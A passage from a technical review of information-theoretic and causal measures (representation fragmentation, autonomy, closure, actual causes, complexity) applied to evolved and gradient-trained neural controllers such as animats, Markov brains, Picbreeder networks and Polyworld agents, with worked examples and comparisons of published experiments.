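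The matrices for this last quarter do not contain perfect information about many features, including ones the agent needed earlier. Bohm and colleagues suggest that the agent may store information in the world, since its position relative to the block reflects its decision, or that it may settle on a movement and then lose the information that led to it. In either case, an agent with a low R late in a trial may still have distinguished the blocks earlier.

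### Complex flow and mutations

Brains that perform perfectly can differ greatly in their number of arrows. To test whether the extra complexity has a downside, Bohm and colleagues made 100 mutants of each perfect brain from the block task and divided the mutants' average score by the original's score. Brains with more arrows lost more fitness when mutated.

In Markov brains, this might only be because complex brains have more gates, so more of the genome is exposed to harmful mutations. But the same relationship appeared in recurrent networks, where the number of weights is fixed. Fragmented or encrypted information therefore itself seems to be fragile, though the evidence is a correlation among evolved networks, not an experiment that changed the information flow directly.

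Bohm and colleagues speculate that encryption might provide a reserve of integrated information that helps when the environment changes, much as Albantakis and colleagues suggested for controllers with a main complex. Neither group tested its suggestion. They also did not compute each other's measures, so it is unclear whether the animats with a high Φ^Max are also the ones with complex flow.

### Evolution compared with backpropagation

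All the networks described so far came from simulated evolution, but most modern neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error, whereas mutations change only a few at a time.

Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, used neuroevolution and backpropagation to train the same recurrent architecture, with 16 recurrent nodes. The network sees a block for two of four time steps and must then classify it as large or small, bright or dark, and left or right. Each method produced 50 networks that all performed perfectly.

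To follow the information, they used transfer entropy, the information that node *i* adds about the next state of node *j*. It is the kind of term that Langer and Ay summed to get Φ_T, without the condition on the sensors:

I(B^j_t+1; B^i_t | B^j_t)

In an earlier study of single pairs of nodes, Hintze and Adami found no difference between evolution and backpropagation. They then replaced the source node *i* with sets of up to 15 nodes. The information transferred per source node was highest for sets of three in the evolved networks and for sets of two in the networks trained by backpropagation. The evolved networks transferred more information per node and lost less performance when noise disturbed their weights. The distributions of weights were very similar, although the evolved networks had more weights near zero.

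"More focused" in the title refers to the larger amount of information per node, even though the best group of nodes is slightly bigger. Hintze and Adami suggest that larger groups protect information by storing it redundantly. This seems to conflict with the 2018 conclusion that sparse representations resist noise, since two nodes that hold the same bit add a full bit to the overlap across nodes. Both conclusions could be right, because one experiment had noise in the sensors and the other had noise in the weights.

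The link between information transfer and robustness is also uncertain. Transfer entropy did not correlate at any set size with how much performance fell when noise disturbed the corresponding weights, so the network's performance may not depend on the measured information flow. Neither group showed any sign of encryption, presumably because XOR is difficult for this type of network.

In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hintze and Adami also developed a method for measuring how much information flows through a chosen set of hidden nodes. To avoid testing every possible set, the method starts with all the hidden nodes and repeatedly removes the one that carries the least information. It worked only for networks without feedback, and *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (2025) extends it to recurrent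 ones.

### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar, Clune and colleagues, shows a more dramatic contrast between networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a hidden node's activity across all positions can also be viewed as a picture.

Kumar and colleagues take their main example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 images at a time, with no set target. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. The researchers converted the network that produced it into an equivalent layered network. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

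The evolved and trained networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden nodes differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden nodes form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, whereas every such change in the trained network distorts the picture without any recognisable meaning.

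Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because the network produces the same regularity, such as the shape of each half of the face, by separate mechanisms. They also call it entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs others. Their term for the opposite is a unified factored representation, and they hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations even in large models.

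Fracture differs from fragmentation. In a fragmented representation, several nodes must be read together to recover one piece of information, while a fractured network contains several versions of the same thing. Kumar and colleagues rely on how the hidden nodes look and what happens when someone changes the weights, and do not calculate an information measure for either property. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the distinction in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent in everything one observes and still respond differently to an intervention.

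The Picbreeder skull does not show that evolution produces better representations than gradient descent, because Picbreeder also differs from ordinary training in having human breeders, no fixed target and a network structure that grows over time. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured representations when they optimise for a single fixed objective. Animats evolve under such an objective, and the needlessly encrypted delays in the *n*-back task fit this expectation.

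*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder experiment with vision-language models instead of people choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but none of its weights had clear effects such as opening the mouth. The comparison is imperfect because the skull was a different picture and the evolved network's structure could still grow. Even so, it suggests that human choices account for part of the original result.

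### Representation and forgetting

In 2018, Hintze and colleagues speculated that densely spread representations might also cause catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities when it learns something new. Lehman and Stanley tested a related idea in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They repeatedly trained networks to change part of a picture and then change it back, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

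Over 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks forgot less than networks trained by gradient descent in all four tests where the change suited the original picture, such as opening the skull's mouth. Lehman and Stanley had searched over sizes, optimisers and activation functions and used the best gradient-trained networks they found. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, every network forgot a great deal.

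The target pictures came from varying single weights in the Picbreeder networks, which might have made the task easy for them. However, Lehman and Stanley found that the weight that controls the mouth opening was not among those that changed most during training. The Picbreeder networks' advantage also held for some new targets drawn by an image-editing model. Adding spare neurons to these networks made them forget more, which supports the idea that a compact, shared representation protects them.

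Gradient descent can also produce networks that resist forgetting. Lehman and Stanley trained new networks with an added objective that rewarded them for arranging their internal states as a Picbreeder network does. These networks forgot less than ordinary ones but more than the Picbreeder originals. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a similar objective, based on a model of the regular patterns in the hidden nodes of Picbreeder networks. The training method therefore seems to matter less than the objective.

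### Factored directions instead of factored nodes

Ordinary gradient descent may favor representing features separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Five hidden processes jointly generated each symbol, but nothing in the data indicated that there were five. Representing every combination of their states takes 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately takes 10 in total. The networks used about 10, even though some versions had enough capacity for all 242. When the processes depended on one another, so that separating them reduced accuracy, the networks still separated them first and added dimensions later.

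This result comes from artificial data with a known structure and concerns directions in activity space, not individual nodes. A direction can involve every node at once, which greatly affects smearedness. Suppose two independent features, *f* and *g*, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the sensors show neither.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Information per node about each feature | Overlap within nodes | Overlap across nodes |
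|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | f | g | 1 bit about its own, 0 about the other | 0 | 0 |
| Network B | f + g | f − g | 0.5 bits about both | 1 | 1 |

In network B, node 1 is 0 half the time, which gives no information about *f*. Otherwise it is 2 or −2, which determines *f*, so on average it carries 0.5 bits about *f*. The same holds for the other three combinations of node and feature. Both networks hold the same information, and adding or subtracting B's two nodes recovers each feature. By the standard of Shai and colleagues, B is as well factored as A, but its smearedness is 2 bits higher in total and each feature's fragmentation is 2 instead of 1.

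Kumar and colleagues checked whether the skull network's disorder came from reading the network node by node. They looked at its activity along other directions and changed its weights in random combinations, and the disorder remained. Hintze and colleagues did not make a similar check in 2018, so some of the smearing in their recurrent networks and LSTMs could come from reading them node by node.

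## Measures of autonomy

R does not show whether the controller or the world determines what the animat does next. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, found surprisingly few attempts to measure autonomy, although many disciplines treat it as a basic concept. They made what they called a tentative proposal, in which an autonomous system is free of outside control (non-heteronomy) and determines its own states.

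### Two formulas for autonomy

Let *X* be the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. If someone who knows the environment's recent history can predict the system's next state, the environment seems to be in control. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) therefore identifies non-heteronomy with the uncertainty that such an observer still has, H(X_t+1 | E_t). But uncertainty alone is not enough, because a coin that someone flips at every step is also unpredictable and does not determine its own next state. Bertschinger and colleagues subtract the uncertainty that remains for an observer who also knows the system's present state:

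A_m = H(X_t+1 | E_t, …, E_t−m+1) − H(X_t+1 | X_t, E_t, …, E_t−m+1)

A_m is the conditional mutual information between the system's present and next states, given the last *m* states of the environment. This definition uses Albantakis's convention of counting *m* from one, so A_1 conditions only on the environment's present state. Bertschinger and colleagues count *m* from zero.

This works when the system cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls the environment, however, the environment's history is a product of the system's own activity, and conditioning on it would hide that control. In this case Bertschinger and colleagues ignore the environment and use

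A* = I(X_t; X_t+1)

which is the whole-system predictive information from the maze experiment. An animat is somewhere between the two cases, since its movements affect what it senses but do not determine which way a block falls.

### Closure and its relation to autonomy

A related pair of measures describes how far a system is closed off from its environment. The information flow from the environment is what the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state:

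J = I(X_t+1; E_t | X_t)

A system with a J of zero is informationally closed. This is trivial if the system has nothing to do with its surroundings, like a clock in a sealed box. It is more interesting if the system carries information about the environment and still needs no new input. Non-trivial informational closure measures this:

NTIC = I(X_t+1; E_t) − I(X_t+1; E_t | X_t)

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, derive all of these quantities from the information that the system and its environment jointly provide about the system's next state. One can split this total in two ways:

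I(X_t+1; X_t, E_t) = A* + J = A_1 + I(X_t+1; E_t)

The first split attributes as much information as possible to the system and leaves J to the environment, while the second attributes as much as possible to the environment and leaves A_1 to the system. Rearranging the equation gives NTIC = A* − A_1, so a positive NTIC is information that could be attributed to either the system or the environment.

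The table gives the values for five agents that each have a single on-off node, in an environment that is also a single bit. A random environment is set by a fair coin flip at every step. An alternating environment switches between 0 and 1, and the agents in it always have the opposite value to the environment's.

| Agent's next state | Environment | A* | A_1 | J | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
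| Copy of the environment | Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of its own state | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite of its own state | Alternating | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of the environment | Alternating | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its own state XOR the environment | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two agents in the alternating environment get the same values because their recordings are identical, even though one would keep switching if the environment disappeared and the other only follows the environment. The recordings would be the same if the agent switched by itself and the environment copied it. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that when agent and environment influence each other, it remains ambiguous which of them caused the correlations. Krakauer and colleagues similarly point out that closure requires only that the system's own state already predicts whatever influence the environment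 has, not that the system is causally independent.

The alternating agents also show why some researchers treat NTIC as a measure of modelling. Their states match the environment without taking in new information from it. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) describes NTIC as a possible way to capture modelling in a system whatever its internal structure, even if it has no explicit representations. Unlike R, NTIC does not subtract what the present sensors show, so it cannot distinguish an agent that is synchronized with the world from one that merely follows a predictable world.

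In the XOR agent, neither the agent's state nor the environment alone gives any information about the next state. A_1 assigns the whole bit to the agent, while J assigns it to the environment. Bertschinger and colleagues regard such synergy as an unsolved problem, because one cannot attribute the cause to either side alone.

The values also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Krakauer and colleagues want to use the measures to discover individuals, such as cells or ant colonies, by adding variables to a candidate system until its autonomy stops rising. They show that neither A* nor A_1 can fall when a system absorbs part of its environment. So a larger network can score higher than a smaller one simply because it includes more variables.

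### Autonomy from linear regression

A_m requires the probabilities of all combinations of states, which are hard to estimate for continuous variables. *Measuring Autonomy by Multivariate Autoregressive Modelling* (Seth, 2007) proposes a measure that needs only regression. It builds on Granger causality, a method from econometrics in which one variable counts as a cause of another if its past improves predictions of the other's future.

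Seth's measure, G-autonomy, applies this idea to a variable and its own past. One first predicts the variable from the past of external variables and then adds the variable's own past as a predictor:

G-autonomy = ln (error variance without its own past / error variance with its own past)

If predicting a variable from external variables alone gives an error variance of 4, and adding the variable's own past reduces it to 1, its G-autonomy is ln 4, or about 1.39.

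Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, show that Granger causality is twice the corresponding transfer entropy when all variables are Gaussian. By the same reasoning, G-autonomy is twice the conditional mutual information between a variable's past and its next state, given the external past. In the example, a G-autonomy of 1.39 corresponds to 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. G-autonomy is therefore close to A_m, except that it can use several past states of the system instead of one.

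A_1 and G-autonomy can differ completely for on-off nodes. The XOR agent has an A_1 of 1 bit but a G-autonomy of zero, because its next state has no linear relationship with its own state or the environment's.

Barrett and colleagues also extend the measure from single variables to groups. If an exact duplicate of an autonomous variable is added to the data, the duplicate's past predicts everything that the variable's own past does, so the variable no longer appears autonomous, though the two together do. Evolved controllers often store the same bit in several nodes, so measuring nodes one at a time could miss autonomy in the same way.

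In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. Information measures likewise rose with fitness in the maze, and both results are open to the objection that many properties of a controller change as it adapts.

### Setting the states by hand

Intervention can distinguish the two agents in the alternating environment. If an experimenter sets each agent's state to 0 or 1 at random, the chosen value fully determines the self-switching agent's next state, so the two states share 1 bit of information. The copying agent's next state does not depend on the chosen value, so the measure is 0 bits. Bertschinger and colleagues define causal versions of their measures for cases where the wiring is known.

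These causal measures set the system's states as often as they occur in its normal activity. Effective information, as Albantakis uses the term, sets every state equally often and measures how much the present state of the whole network determines its next one. In the maze experiment, the same term meant the information lost by cutting a network into parts. The 1.5 bits found for the two-node network with an AND and an XOR output are effective information in Albantakis's newer sense.

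Albantakis also computes a causal version of A_m, in which all states are equally likely. In both this version and the observed one, the agent's sensors represent the environment, which sets them directly, and the system consists of the internal nodes and motors. All of her agents are deterministic, so the second term of the formula is zero, and the observed A_m is the variety of internal and motor states that the last *m* sensor readings do not explain.

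### Which nodes caused an action

A network can determine its own states without using them to control its movements. Actual-cause analysis addresses this by examining one action at a time. *What caused what?* (2017) presents the framework, which identifies the causes in a single transition between two states of a network. For a motor, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the motor's state and a set of nodes that feed into it, in the states they had one step earlier.
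2. Starting from the assumption that all earlier states are equally likely, work out how much more probable the set's actual state becomes once one knows the motor's state. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the causal strength, in bits.
3. Repeat this for every set of nodes. The set with the greatest causal strength is the actual cause, and if several sets tie, the smallest counts.

Suppose, for example, that a motor switches on only if a sensor and an internal node are both on.

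| Sensor | Internal node | Motor | Actual cause | Causal strength | Internal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both nodes being on | 2 bits | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Sensor being off | 0.415 bits | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Internal node being off | 0.415 bits | 100% |

When the motor is on, both nodes must have been on, so the probability of their joint state rises from 1/4 to 1. When the motor is off, the probability that the sensor was off rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. The internal node's share of the cause ranges from none to all across the three rows, even though the wiring is the same.

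*When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) applied this analysis to animats in the falling-block game. In one example, an animat moves right at two different moments. One of its sensors, though connected to both motors, is not part of any cause at the first moment but contributes to the movement at the second.

Fifty populations evolved for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions: Task 1, Task 1 with only one sensor, and Task 3, which has four block sizes. At the end, 49 of the Task 1 animats and 48 of the Task 3 animats had a fitness of at least 80%, but only 11 of those with one sensor did. The main comparisons include only these 11 from the one-sensor condition, so the results for that condition apply to animats that performed well despite having one sensor.

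In the one-sensor animats, internal nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes than in the standard Task 1 animats. In Task 3, the share was about the same as in Task 1, so a harder task does not always increase it, but each cause involved more nodes. Juel and colleagues suggest that the animats in Task 3 must choose between the same few movements in a wider range of situations, so their actions depend on combinations of sensors and internal nodes. The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between the conditions, so a wiring diagram would not have shown these differences in causes.

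Juel and colleagues also traced each chain of causes back for up to 15 steps, stopping earlier if only sensors remained. The chains were longer and more varied in both harder conditions than in Task 1, which fits the greater need for memory. They leave open whether the cause of a cause is itself a cause, which philosophers still dispute.

### Ninety-seven agents that completed every path

Albantakis compared these measures on the path-following task, with 50 runs in each of three conditions. The agents had up to four internal nodes, three motors, and four or five sensors. Evolution ran three times as long in the conditions where the meanings of the cues changed from trial to trial. She selected one agent from the final generation of each run and analysed only those that completed all the paths. All of these agents also completed two new test paths.

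| | Two cues, fixed meanings | Two cues, random meanings | Four cues, random meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 50,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Agents that completed every path | 50 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Average number of connected internal nodes | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Observed A_4 | About 0 bits | About 1 bit | About 1 bit |

Because all 97 agents completed the paths, differences between them within a condition reflect how they did it more than whether they could.

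The observed A_4 hardly varied within a condition. Albantakis concludes that A_4 reflects the demands of the task rather than the agent's implementation. She suggests that the 1 bit in the condition with two random cues is the agent's memory of which cue means which turn.

That explanation cannot cover every agent in the four-cue condition, where two sensors encode the cues. No successful agent used both sensors, and two of the 16 used neither, so those two completed the paths without being able to tell the cues apart. Albantakis reports about 1 bit for all the agents in the conditions with random meanings. In these two agents, the bit must be something else, such as a record of which way the agent last tried to turn, which would allow the kind of error recovery that some digital organisms used.

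A* differed between all three conditions and was highest in agents with feedback. It was almost the same as the entropy of the network's states, with a correlation of 0.99, so in these agents it mainly measures how many different states the network visits. J and NTIC differed little between the conditions.

The causal A_4 was also higher on average when the meanings of the cues were random, but unlike the observed version it varied widely between agents in the same condition. Its correlation was 0.93 with effective information and 0.70 with the observed A_4. Since the observed A_4 barely varies within a condition, the latter correlation must come almost entirely from the difference between conditions, so it is not evidence that the two versions rank agents in the same order on the same task.

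Albantakis found that intervening on the agents' networks reversed the order of the three conditions on Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in a sequence of states. She calculated it first from the agents' recorded activity, then from the activity that followed when she set a network to each possible state and held its sensors constant. The two-cue random condition scored highest after intervention. She infers that the environment accounts for nearly all of the complexity in the agents with fixed cues, while the other agents have a potential for complex activity that the task does not fully use.

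The share of actual causes in internal nodes varied widely in all three conditions and did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. Albantakis takes this to mean that this share reflects a separate aspect of autonomous behaviour.

### Self-determination, closure and agency

Albantakis groups the measures by the aspect of autonomy they capture.

| Aspect | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
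| Self-determination | How much does the system determine its own internal states? | A_m, A*, their causal versions, effective information |
| Closure | Does the system form an entity distinct from its environment? | J, NTIC, Φ^Max, size of the largest group of nodes connected in both directions |
| Agency | Do internal mechanisms determine the system's actions? | Internal share of actual causes |

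Three of her agents show how far these aspects can diverge. One agent from the condition with two random cues has a high causal A_4, Φ^Max and internal share. An agent with fixed cues has a low causal A_4 and a Φ^Max of zero, but a high internal share. Another agent with fixed cues has an intermediate causal A_4 and a low internal share.

An agent can have a high internal share but very little self-determination. In a simple relay, for example, an internal node copies a random sensor and a motor copies the internal node. The internal node directly causes every movement, so the internal share is 100%. But the sensor reading from two steps earlier determines every movement, so A_2 is zero. Tracing the causes back one more step, as Juel and colleagues do, would lead to the sensor. Conversely, an agent whose internal nodes determine one another's states but seldom affect the motors could have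 high self-determination and a low internal share.

Juel and colleagues consider a definition under which an agent must maintain its own causal borders and its actions must originate inside them. A network with no main complex would not meet this definition, even if its internal share were high.

Albantakis argues that autonomy should depend on how a controller is built, which implies that two agents with identical behaviour can differ greatly in autonomy. Someone who thinks autonomy concerns only the relation between an agent's behaviour and its environment would see the wide variation in the causal measures as a defect. Even the observed A_m does not fully fit that view, because an internal node that switches on and off at every step and affects nothing else could add 1 bit to A_4 without changing any movement.

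### Whether memory counts as autonomy

In the short report *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. Non-heteronomy seems to require discounting any information that came from the environment. However, in a deterministic controller that always starts in the same state, this discounts all memory, as it would for R. A_m is then zero for every such agent once *m* covers the whole trial, whether the agent reacts by reflex or learns from experience.

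Agents with random gates can keep a positive value. Albantakis warns that with a large enough *m*, A_m may capture only noise from the system's own units. The system must keep this noise for at least one step, because a fresh coin flip at every step adds nothing to the mutual information between successive states.

Suppose one agent tries a turn, learns what the cue means and remembers it for the rest of the trial, while another flips an internal coin at the start and treats the cue according to the result. When computed with the complete sensor history, A_m is zero for the agent that learned and 1 bit for the one that guessed. The measure therefore ranks an agent that ignores the evidence above one that uses it, which is hardly what most people mean by autonomy, although one could defend the result because the guess has no source in the environment.

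Albantakis accepts that discounting memory may sometimes make sense but argues against discounting it altogether, because memory frees an agent from "the immediacy of the environment" and tasks that need it also favour more complex and integrated controllers. Her agents with fixed cues illustrate another problem with counting only some kinds of stored information. Evolution built the meaning of the cues into these agents' wiring, and their A_4 is about zero. Agents that have to store the same kind of information in their states during a trial have an A_4 of about 1 bit. The information comes from the environment in both cases, so A_4 partly measures whether an agent keeps it in its wiring or in its states.

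Reporting A_m for many values of *m* would be more informative than choosing one. A_m is zero from *m* = 1 for the copying agent in a random environment, and from *m* = 2 for the relay. For an agent that learned a cue, it should stay positive until *m* reaches back to the moment of learning. The curve would show how far back an observer must know the environment to predict the agent, without requiring anyone to decide whether a stored bit belongs to the agent or the world.

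However, long histories are hard to sample. Four on-off sensors allow up to 65,536 histories over four steps, and each further step multiplies that number by 16. If most histories occur only once in the recordings, the next state appears perfectly predictable, and the estimate of A_m falls towards zero even for a noisy agent.

By contrast, the causal A_m of a network with a node that copies itself stays at 1 bit or more however large *m* is. If an experimenter sets all the nodes at random and then runs the network for *m* steps, that node still has its original value, which cannot be inferred from the sensor readings. The causal A_m measures the network's capacity to hold information, including capacity that the agent may never use while following a path.

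## Selecting agents for the measure itself

A measure can rise with fitness even if the property it measures does not help the agents adapt. A more direct test of whether it helps is to reward agents for the measure as well as the task, and see whether they get better at the task. Schossau, Adami and Hintze ran this test with eight measures in *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*.

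### Adding a measure to the fitness score

They expected this to help because many useful mutations have no effect at first. For example, a mutation might give an animat a node that stores a sensor reading before any gate connects that node to the motors. The animat behaves as before, so selection doesn't favour the mutation, and it will probably disappear by chance. If the mutation also raises a measure that counts towards fitness, it is more likely to spread, and a later mutation can connect the memory to the motors. This could matter in the falling-block game of Marstaller and colleagues, where most populations get stuck at around 80% of maximum fitness.

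The researchers combined the task and the measure in one formula:

fitness = 1.1^α × (κ/κ_max + 1)

Here α is performance on the task (in the block game, the number of trials the animat gets right), κ is the animat's value on the measure, and κ_max is the measure's theoretical maximum. An animat with a κ of zero keeps its ordinary score, and one whose κ equals κ_max doubles it. Each extra correct trial multiplies the score by 1.1, so doubling the score is equivalent to getting a little over seven more trials right. For example, an animat that gets 40 of the 80 trials right with a κ of κ_max scores less than one that gets 48 right with a κ of zero. The bonus therefore mainly affects the ranking of animats that play about equally well.

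The second task was to generate random numbers. The animat had no body or surroundings and received a single input that alternated between 0 and 1 for 500 steps. Its score was the compressed length of its output, which rewarded irregularity. All gates were deterministic, so they could not supply randomness. R is undefined here because there is no environment to represent.

### Which measures helped

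For each measure and each task, the researchers ran 128 populations for 10,000 generations and compared them with populations selected on the task alone. They published a preprint in 2015 and the journal article in 2016. Schossau's dissertation, *Evolution of Decision-Making Systems* (2017), revised the preprint's results and added significance tests. The table shows both accounts of the block game.

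| Measure | What it rewards | 2015 preprint | 2017 dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ_atom | Integration across single nodes | Helped | Helped (p < 0.05) |
| Graph diameter | A long shortest path between the two most distant nodes | Helped | Helped (p < 0.05) |
| Gamma Index | A large share of all possible connections | Hurt | Helped (p < 0.0001) |
| Sparseness | A small share of all possible connections | Among the two best | Hurt (p < 0.05) |
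| Genome length | Room for more gates | Among the two best | No significant gain |
| R | Information about the world beyond the sensors | Helped | No significant gain |
| Sensor-to-motor predictive information | Motors that follow the sensors | Did not help | No significant gain |
| Sensor-to-sensor predictive information | Sensor readings that predict the next readings | Did not help | Hurt (p < 0.01) |

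The preprint and the dissertation contradict each other on the Gamma Index and sparseness. These measures are opposites, so swapping their labels would produce this reversal, but Schossau does not explain the change. The preprint's conclusions already list the Gamma Index as helpful, which contradicts its results section. The dissertation is the better guide because it is later and includes the tests. There, Φ_atom, graph diameter and the Gamma Index also improved random-number generation (p < 0.01).

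The researchers show the size of the gains only in charts. In the preprint's chart of the block game, fewer than 40 of the 128 populations evolved perfect play even with the best bonus.

Predictive information probably failed because it rewards animats for reacting to what they sense, whereas both tasks need memory. Schossau explains the successes by noting that Markov brains start small and have to grow to match the problem, which density would encourage and sparseness would hold back.

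This explanation weakens the case for integrated information. The Gamma Index only counts connections, yet it had the most significant effect in the block game and takes much less computation than Φ_atom. Selecting for the Gamma Index also raised nearly all the other measures, and selecting for nearly any of them raised the Gamma Index. A bonus for Φ_atom may therefore have worked by adding connections, with integration as a side effect. The experiment did not compare networks of equal density but different Φ_atom, a test that would separate the two explanations.

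The researchers also selected animats on each measure alone, without the task. In random-number generation, only Φ_atom improved performance, and only slightly.

### A closer look at rewarding R

Kirkpatrick tested the bonus for R in 800 populations over 40,000 generations of the block game. Animats evolved with the bonus performed better than those without it (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷), although with so many runs, even a modest gain could produce a tiny p-value. Schossau's 128 shorter runs may have been too few to detect the gain. The bonus also helped Markov brains built from other kinds of gates, including probabilistic gates and small neural networks.

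Faster adaptation might have made the animats brittle, so Kirkpatrick tested them with block sizes and sensor gaps they had not met during evolution. Wherever the difference was significant, animats evolved with the bonus did better than those evolved without it. The two groups did equally well when he added sensor noise only after evolution, but the bonus led to better performance when noise was present during evolution. With the bonus, animats evolved on a small sample of the 64 possible trials also did about as well as those evolved on all of them.

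Kirkpatrick then looked for the reason, using Markov brains that could combine five types of gate. Mutations along the line of descent changed R and fitness differently in brains evolved with the bonus than in brains evolved without it. This fits the idea that the bonus preserves mutations that become beneficial later, though it is not direct proof. Both groups of brains contained similar proportions of feedback loops, so the bonus did not seem to work by producing a different kind of network.

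But more R is not always better. Kirkpatrick used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts agents into bins by chosen properties and keeps the best performer in each bin. With R and smearedness as the properties, average performance in the block game was highest where R was between 0.8 and 1.0 bits, out of the at most 3 bits that the block's size, direction and location could supply. In a task where the agent had to compare two numbers shown one after the other, the best range was 1.0 to 1.2 bits. The best range of smearedness also differed between the tasks.

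These experiments justify using R or Φ_atom as a guide when evolving controllers of this type for these tasks. But rewarding a measure adds a selection pressure that the task alone may not create. Larry Yaeger's group used a simulated ecosystem called Polyworld to study whether selection raises such a measure without that reward.

### Natural selection and random survival in Polyworld

Polyworld has no task score. Agents that find food and mates leave offspring, and the others die out. Each agent sees a row of pixels, and a neural network of up to 217 neurons controls its seven behaviours: moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, and adjusting its light and focus.

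The measure is a simplified version of one that Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1994:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(x_i | X − x_i)

The measure takes the entropy of the whole network and subtracts, for each neuron, the uncertainty that remains when the states of all the others are known. It is meant to be high when neurons cooperate but are also specialised.

| Nodes | Entropy of the whole | Sum of remaining uncertainties | C |
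|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent coin flips | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Three copies of one coin flip | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two coin flips and their XOR | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Multi-information, one of the measures in the maze experiment, gives the last two networks the opposite order, with 2 bits for the copies and 1 bit for the XOR. Both measures compare nodes at a single moment, so neither detects memory.

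C could rise over evolution even if it were useless. The first agents have almost the smallest possible brains, so random changes can hardly make them simpler and tend to make them more complex. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity in evolution. Biologists call such a trend passive, and they call a trend driven when selection produces it.

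Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, separated the two by running every simulation twice:

1. In the driven run, agents live, mate and die as a result of their own behaviour, and the program records the time of every birth and death.
2. The passive run starts from the same population. Whenever a birth occurred in the driven run, two randomly chosen agents have an offspring. Whenever a death occurred, a randomly chosen agent dies.

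The two runs have identical population sizes and similar numbers of mutations, but in the passive run an agent's behaviour has no effect on its survival. Yaeger and colleagues ran ten such pairs for 30,000 time steps each, or about 400 generations.

### What happened once the agents were good enough

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity grew significantly faster in the driven runs than in the passive runs. The original agents could not sustain their numbers, so they had to evolve or die out, and more complex brains evidently helped. Complexity then levelled off in the driven runs but kept rising in the passive runs, which caught up at around step 7,000 and were significantly higher from about step 8,000 until the end. Final complexity averaged 0.33 in the passive runs and 0.275 in the driven runs.

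*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) links the plateau to behaviour. The world had two food patches, which held 80% and 20% of the food. By about step 4,000, agents in the driven runs had spread between the patches roughly in proportion to the food, and the distribution changed little after step 7,000. Agents in the passive runs never did so. Once a population could find food and mates efficiently, most changes to the brain were harmful, so selection kept complexity near its existing level. The energy needs of larger brains cannot explain the plateau, because Yaeger had set neurons and synapses to use no energy.

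In three of the ten driven runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, to about the level of the passive runs. Yaeger and colleagues think a better behaviour had appeared and spread through the population. Complexity might have risen again in more runs if they had lasted longer.

They conclude that evolution at this scale is always driven, though not always towards greater complexity, counting selection for stability as a driven trend. In their results, selection pushed complexity up while the agents were poorly adapted and mostly stopped doing so afterwards.

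Other researchers disagree about how far such results apply. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that the growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, evolved the body shapes of simulated machines for locomotion and found that complexity rose more than chance would predict. When complexity was penalized, more complex bodies evolved in complex environments than in a simple one. In a world as simple as this version of Polyworld, selection may therefore do little to push complexity beyond a modest level.

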